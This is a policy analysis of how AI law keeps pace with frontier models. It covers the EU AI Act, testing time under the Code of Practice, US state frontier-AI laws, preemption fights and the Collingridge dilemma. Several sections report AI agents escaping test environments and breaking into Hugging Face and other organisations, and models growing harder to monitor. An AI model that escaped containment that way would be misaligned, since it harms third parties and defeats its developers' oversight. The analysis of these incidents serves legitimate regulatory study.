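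Even if a model passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean trials, that limit is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million uses. Proving that a system meets the aviation standard this way would take about three billion hours without a failure. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, so even the 0.03% limit would be too optimistic for deliberate misuse.

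Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate and statistical tools to check whether a system stays within it. Their method is promising for a system with one narrow task, and they demonstrate it on automatic braking. It would be hard to apply to the Code's four named risks, because nobody can list all the ways a person might use a general-purpose model to plan an attack. Each company therefore sets its own levels of acceptable risk under the Code and justifies them to the AI Office.

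Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies make important judgements, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The objection is slightly overstated for companies that signed the Code, because they must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and record key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them. But the public sees at most a summary, so outsiders can't compare how long two companies tested for the same risk.

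### What the AI Office has told companies

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told TVN24 that competition had become so tough that companies might release products they hadn't tested enough. At a conference in Dublin in October 2026, she went further and said companies weren't investing enough time and resources in testing, according to krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*. She didn't name the companies in either report or say how many days of testing would be enough.

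The instructions on external evaluation that the Commission sent with its August requests may be more specific. In public, the AI Office has focused on who should do the testing and where. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside the developer's company.

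Embedded evaluators could ease the shortage of time, because they would already know the company's tools and could start before a model was finished. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 giving them a desk, a badge, a work computer and the freedom to publish what they find. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. But ECO's opinion piece *A outra metade da “fronteira” da IA* points out that Brussels can already demand external evaluations and lacks people to carry them out. Evaluators who depend on a company for daily access may also find it harder to criticise it.

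Just getting access to a model for testing can take the EU a long time. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model and still had no access, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models without waiting for a demand.

By the autumn, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*, the agency received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch but had to wait until September for Mythos 5. The article counts this as a five-month delay, starting from an April announcement. Anthropic published the safety documentation for Mythos 5 itself in June, so the delay for that model was closer to three months. Even in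 that time, Anthropic released two or three newer models.

Under the procedural rules on EUR-Lex, when the Commission orders a provider to open a model for evaluation, the order must set a time limit for giving access. It can also specify how fast the model has to respond during the tests. The rules set no standard number of days, so the Commission can demand urgent access after an incident, but companies can't plan for the deadline.

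### Rushed tests or outdated reports

The Code's deadlines leave room for real testing because the main deadline is the release itself, and the company chooses that date. The Code does not require Anthropic to finish testing a model in 21 days. If the tests aren't finished, it requires Anthropic to wait. Companies hurry because their competitors do, and giving them longer to file a report would not relieve that pressure.

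A staged release, which the Code lists among its examples of safety measures, can reduce the conflict. The company first gives the model to vetted users, then widens access as it learns how they use it. This gives evaluators more time without stopping all sales, but it works poorly for a model that anyone can download.

Outdated reports are also a problem, mostly for the AI Office. If ten companies each released five large models a year, it would receive about 50 Model Reports, nearly one a week, along with updates and incident reports. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the chapter's drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. With too few people to read the reports, the AI Office might still be asking questions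 about one model when its successor came out.

But a report on a superseded model keeps much of its value. Banks and software firms don't replace the model inside a product every seven weeks, so people may keep using the old model for years. The next assessment also builds on the old one. The AI Office can compare what a company said it would develop over the next six months with what it released. A company that repeatedly underestimates its own models probably needs wider safety margins.

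Rushed testing is the more serious failure, because a later report can correct an earlier one but can't undo an attack that a badly tested model made possible. It is harder to establish whether testing is being rushed. Virkkunen's complaint is the most direct claim by a regulator, but she gave no figures. The AI Office is well placed to check it, because the Code requires each Model Report to describe the resources, including time, that the company gave its internal and external evaluators. The office could publish the typical number of testing days for each risk without naming a company or revealing a trade secret.

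## Does a law built on market release cover a model still under test?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, but a model can do serious damage before then. In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Lawyers and the European Commission disagree over whether the Act applied to those tests.

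### What happened in the tests

An agent is a model with tools that let it take many steps on its own, such as writing and running programs. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but one reached the internet during a test on 9 July, and agents then broke into Hugging Face's live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions, and ECO puts the number of agents at more than 700. The Next Web reported that the agents ran on two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol.

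Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests going back to April.

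### What the Act says about the time before release

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects the provisions that determine whether the law covers a model its developer hasn't released.

| Provision | What it says |
|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. It also applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service. |
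| Article 3(9) and (10) | Placing on the market means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. |
| Article 3(11) | Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. |
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. |
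| Article 2(6) | The Act does not apply to models or systems that someone develops and uses only for scientific research and development. |
| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before their release. |
| Recital 97 | A model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. |

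The exemptions exist because, according to Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act "should respect freedom of science" and should not undermine research. They also fit the Act's origins in EU product safety law, which mostly concerns goods that people can buy. A faulty kettle in the manufacturer's laboratory endangers only the people there.

Other parts of the rules address the period before release. Article 55 covers risks from a systemic-risk model's development as well as its use. The Code of Practice applies this "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Its signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The deadline for notifying the Commission can also pass before training ends.

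One way to reconcile these provisions is to read them as requiring a provider that places a model on the market to be able to show that it also dealt with the risks during development. On this reading, a company that abandons a model after testing would have none of these duties for that model, even if the test had caused harm.

### The Commission's response

On 31 July, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before their incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

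The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days after that briefing and sent its first, more general requests for information later in August. On 9 October, Virkkunen held a special meeting of the scientific panel. The agenda on the Commission's page about the panel covered the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what newer models are doing, and models that help build better models. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the experts about incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

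Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a fuller account of that report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and had sent them requests for information. The panel's experts had also warned that many incidents might go unreported.

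Sources disagree on when the AI Office asked about the incidents themselves. Euronews reported that the requests had gone out by mid-October, and people who spoke to Bloomberg also said October. But ECO reported on 9 November that Virkkunen had told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office sent specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November.

Virkkunen's date is probably right, since she gave it on the record only days afterwards. In her Dublin speech on 14 October, she mentioned requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August requests. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she didn't name either company. Euronews may have been describing those August requests. Another possibility is that the AI Office approached the companies informally in October and sent the formal questions in November.

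The panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

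Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, even an honest answer to the Commission's first question could be incomplete.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to the companies and was assessing their replies. The October reports of an "investigation" therefore overstated what the Commission said it had done. As of 4 December, it had announced no proceedings and had not found that either company broke the Act. Any proceedings would examine whether a breach occurred.

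### Are the tests exempt?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He said legislators had never imagined agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

For a model that has never been on the market, Article 2(8) supports him almost word for word. It exempts "any" testing activity before release and doesn't require the test to be careful or successful. The attacks could still be unlawful, because exempt research must comply with other laws. A US nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, though OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

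Scannell's argument is weaker for models already on sale. Euronews reported that lawyers contest the Commission's power to investigate because the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. But Sol was OpenAI's flagship, and if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU, the tests came after its release, so Article 2(8) doesn't exempt them.

The exemption might not cover the second OpenAI model either. If that model shared a large pre-training run with a released version, the Commission would treat the two as one model, already on the market. That is only the Commission's interpretation, and whether it applies would depend on how OpenAI trained the model. For Anthropic, a court would need to know which model was on sale on the day of each break-in, because the company had released Opus 4.7 by June but the earliest tests took place in April.

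### Does an escape bring a model under the Act?

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a different view. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The text gives this reading little support. The phrase about affecting the EU market comes from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which covers which risks count, not when the Act begins to apply. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Putting a system into service requires supplying it for its intended purpose, and entering Hugging Face's systems was not the agents' intended purpose.

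Hardwareluxx points out that the Act's exemption for testing excludes tests under real-world conditions. That exclusion probably doesn't help the Commission, even though Hugging Face's systems were real. In the Act, such tests are planned trials outside a laboratory to gather data on how a system performs, which hardly describes an accidental escape. Even if the exclusion applied, losing the exemption wouldn't by itself bring a model under the Act, because the provider would still have to meet one of the conditions in Article 2(1).

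The virus comparison also weakens the official's reading. Laboratories have a duty to contain dangerous viruses before any escape, so an investigator can check whether they met it. It is hard to say which duty OpenAI broke when its agents got out of the test environment unless the Act already imposed duties while they were inside, in which case it covered the test from the start.

The official may have meant that the Act covers development throughout, but that the Commission will use its powers only when the effects reach the EU. This would be a reasonable use of limited staff time, and the Commission would avoid supervising every experiment. This approach still requires a legal basis for duties during development.

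The effects on the EU are uncertain too. Euronews reported that the attack affected Hugging Face customers in the EU. Hardwareluxx reported that it had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. Both reports could be true if customers were harmed in some other way. The AI Office's questions suggest that it didn't yet know what the effects were.

### Could the breach be in the risk assessment?

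People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading has the best support in the law's text, because Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. OpenAI and Anthropic also had systemic-risk models on the market, so they already owed the Article 55 duties for some of their models.

Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act, including Article 55. If a model is outside the Act during testing, its provider has no duty under Article 55 to assess it. The Code can't create that duty, because a voluntary code cannot extend a regulation.

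The Commission could avoid this question by focusing on models already on the market. If a model escapes during testing, the company could have to update its Model Report on a similar released model, even if the test itself was exempt. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI reconsidered the risks of its released models after July, and whether it had good reason to trust its containment before then. The AI Office's questions about changes in risk assessment fit this approach.

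The case would be narrower than the headlines suggest, because the Commission could penalise a poor assessment of a released model but not the break-in itself. The Commission would have no case under the Act against a developer whose only model was still in testing.

### Models that companies use but do not sell

A company can also put an unreleased model to work for its own staff. Pistillo calls this internal deployment and argues that the Act may cover it. The argument runs as follows:

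- A model that does useful work inside a company is usually part of a system that gives it access to data and tools.
- When the company makes that system available for its own use in the EU, it puts the system into service.
- Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.
- The exemption for testing ends at that point, because it covers only activity before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service.

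Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that using a model inside a business itself counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among their examples of market placement. But Pistillo doubts this reading because it stretches the ordinary meaning of placing something on a market and would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

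The longer route also has problems. It relies on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The same recital excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, although it also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The company's own use must also be "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that the meaning of this phrase is unclear. A US developer could perhaps stay outside the Act by withholding the system, and anything it produces, from its European offices.

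The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) probably wouldn't protect most internal use. Pistillo looks for what "scientific" might mean in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research more leniently than research for products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Training a small model to have a particular fault in order to study it would be a fair equivalent, but developing training methods to improve the next product would not. Pistillo accepts that size is a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still scientific.

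None of this settles the July case, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not doing work for the company. Pistillo's argument would matter if OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using the same models for their ordinary work. Companies often test a model and use it internally at the same time, so the AI Office has good reason to ask whether OpenAI's staff were doing so.

### How the wording fell behind

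Internal use was already known when Parliament and the Council agreed the Act in December 2023. OpenAI had publicly said that it used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Companies have since given their unreleased models more work. Pistillo cites Anthropic's statement that it used Opus 4.7 "substantially internally before deploying it", and METR's finding in early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The leading public model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks, so a developer may use a model internally for longer than that model later leads the market.

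In April 2025, 15 months before the Hugging Face attack, LexisNexis' legal note *EU AI Act* described doubts about whether the Act applied during development and how far the research exemption extended.

Still, there were good reasons to choose release as the trigger. A release is public, whereas people outside a company may not know when it started a test. A law that applied from the first line of code would also have burdened a lot of harmless work. With release as the trigger, a university group, for example, can experiment without first asking a lawyer.

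Broad wording often helps keep a law current, and it helped in Article 55. Because the drafters wrote "development", they didn't have to foresee agents that attack other companies. But they wrote the exemption just as broadly. It covers "any" testing, whether the model is confined to its test environment or connected to the internet, although only a connected model can easily harm outsiders. If the exemption had been limited to contained tests, it would have kept most of the freedom for research, and the question in July would rightly have been whether the test was contained. California's law on frontier models avoids part of the problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

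Changing Article 2 would require the full legislative procedure. The Council adopted the Omnibus ten days before the test at OpenAI, just too early to address the attacks. The Commission can publish its interpretation much faster, but only the Court of Justice can decide whether that interpretation is correct, and it needs a case first. Punto Informatico points out that the Commission's broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies concerned. Until a court decides, developers testing new models in the EU can't be sure which duties apply to them.

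## How have US states and other governments handled the same problem of timing?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and all three are far shorter than the AI Act. They mostly require large developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. California's law took effect 94 days after the governor signed it, while the EU gave model developers a year from the Act's entry into force. The states could move faster partly because they let the companies decide the hardest questions.

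### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California first tried a stricter law. SB 1047, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, would have required developers of large models to safeguard against catastrophic harm. It would also have placed duties on firms that supply computing power for training and created a state board to oversee the models.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation needed to develop them. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom didn't want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he said any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself".

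His point about specialised models was sound, as the dispute over ESM3 later showed. But he seemed to prefer a rule based on a system's "actual risks", which evaluators still have no settled way to measure.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which again selects models by training compute. It also exempts companies with lower revenues from most duties, so by his own argument it should have worried him more. The main difference is that SB 53 lets each developer decide which safeguards it needs. Legislators conceded in the text that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

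California lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require audits. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

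### The three state laws compared

The table draws on the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), because SB 53 doesn't give one.

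| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
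| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time from first signature | 94 days | 378 days | 179 days; 544 for the framework and audit |
| Review of the safety framework | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Report on a new model | By release | By release | By release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
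| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| First official advice on updating the law | By 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

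California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well below it. Every developer above the threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Those that also meet the revenue test must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally. Each company chooses its own capability levels and safeguards, but it must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

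The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover biased hiring, a standard example of a fault that spreads through many products.

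The revenue test delays the fuller duties because it looks at the previous calendar year. A company whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in February wouldn't owe them until January 2028. At the pace of Anthropic's 2026 releases, it could release several models in that time.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass any amendment.

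**New York.** The first version of the RAISE Act was more demanding. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it would have required developers to test each model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without defining how much risk was unreasonable. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, which would have closed one of the gaps in a pure compute threshold.

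Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version after she and legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced most of the text with California's and dropped the distillation rule.

The amendment also moved the start date. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the original text may technically have applied for about a week.

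The wait until January 2027 probably helped New York more than the companies, which had been following nearly the same rules in California for a year. The state needed the time to set up DIGIT, an office in its Department of Financial Services that is funded by the developers it supervises. DIGIT can make rules and add reporting requirements without a new legislative vote. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026.

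A spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The amending bill sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, but it also bars an unregistered developer from operating a covered model in the state. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September, more than three months before the law took effect, that Hochul was considering further additions to it, including emergency shutdown mechanisms.

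**Illinois.** SB 315 made Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators staggered the requirements, so companies must register and report incidents from January 2027 but don't need a framework or an auditor until a year later. This leaves a gap in 2027, when large developers must publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. They will have one anyway, because California and New York require it.

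Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The Illinois act requires auditors to check compliance, but not to test models. A yearly audit suits this task because a company's procedures change less often than its products. But auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and there is little agreement yet on what those are for AI safety. California's draft would have given the profession until 2030 to develop them, two years longer than Illinois does.

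### Fast reports about a narrow class of incidents

New York and Illinois require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. The EU's Code of Practice also allows more than 72 hours for most incidents, including deaths.

But the state laws define a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly. The term covers theft of a model's parameters, tampering with them, or loss of control of the model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

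SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Accounts of the attack mention no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so OpenAI probably had to report it to California only if the agents had deceived the company in that way. Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report, which is due within five days. For an event like this one, how the law defines a reportable incident matters more than whether the deadline is three days or fifteen.

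### Why a disclosure law can start sooner

When California passed SB 53, the largest developers already had safety frameworks, as the legislators noted in the law. A company can also meet the duty to report on a new model with its system card, the safety document that many developers already publish at release. The law could take effect without a code of practice or a staff of state evaluators. In the EU, companies waited for a Code of Practice that arrived 69 days late.

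This approach can also partly keep up with the technology, because a developer can add a test or safeguard to its framework when a model gains a new ability, without waiting for the law to change. The developer must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A company can use the same procedure to relax a limit that has become inconvenient. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. Because companies can be penalised for breaking their promises, and vague promises are easier to keep than demanding ones, lawyers have a reason to advise promising less. Illinois's audits won't remove that incentive, because an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework may find full compliance. The bans on false or misleading statements help more, since they make it risky to describe weak safeguards as strong.

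The state laws also don't let officials test a model or order its withdrawal from the market, both of which the European Commission can do. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine for a single violation is at least fifteen times as large under the AI Act as under SB 53. The gap widens as revenue grows, because the EU's limit rises to 3% of turnover.

SB 53 partly makes up for the lack of inspections by protecting employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the company's response. This could reveal a problem between scheduled reports. But the protection covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments excluded contractors.

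### Attempts to override the state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law overriding these rules. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal broadband money unavailable to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026 and the Federal Trade Commission with a proposed policy statement in July. None of these measures repeals a state statute, and Alan Butler of the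 privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to repeal one.

Pressure can work without that power. Colorado rewrote its own AI Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill with the same 10^26 threshold passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), though the letter may not have been the only reason.

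Proposals in Congress to block state AI laws have become narrower. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would stop states from adding to developers' obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws deal mainly with transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's also requires audits. On 19 November, however, Trahan published an outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Its full text is not yet public.

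Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects that a three-year freeze would prevent states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, answers that inconsistent state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. CCIA's economist estimates that federal pre-emption would leave the US government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

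Schruers's argument is stronger for state AI laws in general than for the three laws on frontier models. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by CCIA's count. The three frontier laws share a compute threshold, a revenue test and most of their definitions, and their fuller duties don't apply to small companies. A developer that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor could satisfy most of what all three require. Each law also lets a company meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, once the state has approved that rule.

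A freeze would stop states from correcting their laws, and it would not guarantee that Congress corrected its own. A federal minimum would avoid this, but companies would still have to track several legislatures. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). For now, developers have to prepare for January 2027 as if the state laws will stand.

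### Governments that rely on agreement

An arrangement that needs no law is the quickest to start. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding".

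The accord covers companies in every state and includes an outside auditor 15 months before Illinois requires one. But it sets no penalty for a signatory that drops the auditor. California's law could give the accord a little indirect force, since a developer that falsely claimed to follow it might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The United Kingdom also relies on cooperation. The government listed no frontier AI bill in its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Even without a statute, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos before the European Commission had access to it. But a developer can refuse a request from the institute, while after August 2026 it could not lawfully refuse one from the Commission.

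### What the record can show so far

As of early December 2026, California's law has applied for eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's do not apply yet. Little is public even about California, because incident reports there are confidential and the state doesn't have to begin publishing yearly summaries until 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly a law can take effect than of whether it makes anyone safer. Three months was a workable phase-in for duties that the largest companies had already met in part, but that is weak evidence that they could have met the EU's duties to evaluate models and reduce risks in the same time.

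Better data won't fully separate the laws' effects, since they all apply to the same few companies. If OpenAI tests its models more carefully in 2027, the reason could be EU, New York or California law, or what happened in July. Reporting deadlines should be easier to compare. From January, a developer with a critical safety incident may have to report it to New York and Illinois within three days and to California within fifteen. If the three-day reports are accurate enough to act on, California will have little reason to keep its longer deadline.

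## Can legislation keep pace with AI?

People argued about whether law can keep up with technology long before large language models existed. Some think legislators act too late, others that they act too early, and others that the supposed gap between law and technology is mostly a misunderstanding. In 2026 the head of a leading AI company took up another proposal, to slow the technology down.

### Collingridge's dilemma

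David Collingridge described the best-known version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can prevent a technology from doing harm only if it can predict the harm and change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify interfering. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). One reason is political resistance from people and companies that have come to depend on the technology, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains.

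If both halves of the Collingridge dilemma are strictly true, no government ever has the knowledge and the power to act at the same time. But knowledge and dependence both grow gradually, so there may be a period when officials know enough to act and can still do so without too much disruption. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable either. He wanted governments to prefer decisions they could reverse if they proved wrong.

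The first half of the dilemma fits general-purpose AI well, since even developers may learn what a model can do only after they release it. The second half fits less well, because a company that sells access through its own service can change or withdraw a model overnight. Open models are the exception, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Dependence on AI in general can also become permanent, even if no single model lasts. A bank that has replaced its customer-service staff with a chatbot, for example, would find it hard to operate without one, even though it could easily switch to another model.

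### Three claims in the "pacing problem"

The phrase "pacing problem" comes from a 2011 book edited by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, regulators are tied up in procedure, and courts are slow. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful rules. The argument combines three claims, which need different evidence.

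Legislatures are slow, but their speed varies a great deal with what a law demands. The AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, and ChatGPT appeared about halfway through. California's governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, because the new bill required much less of companies.

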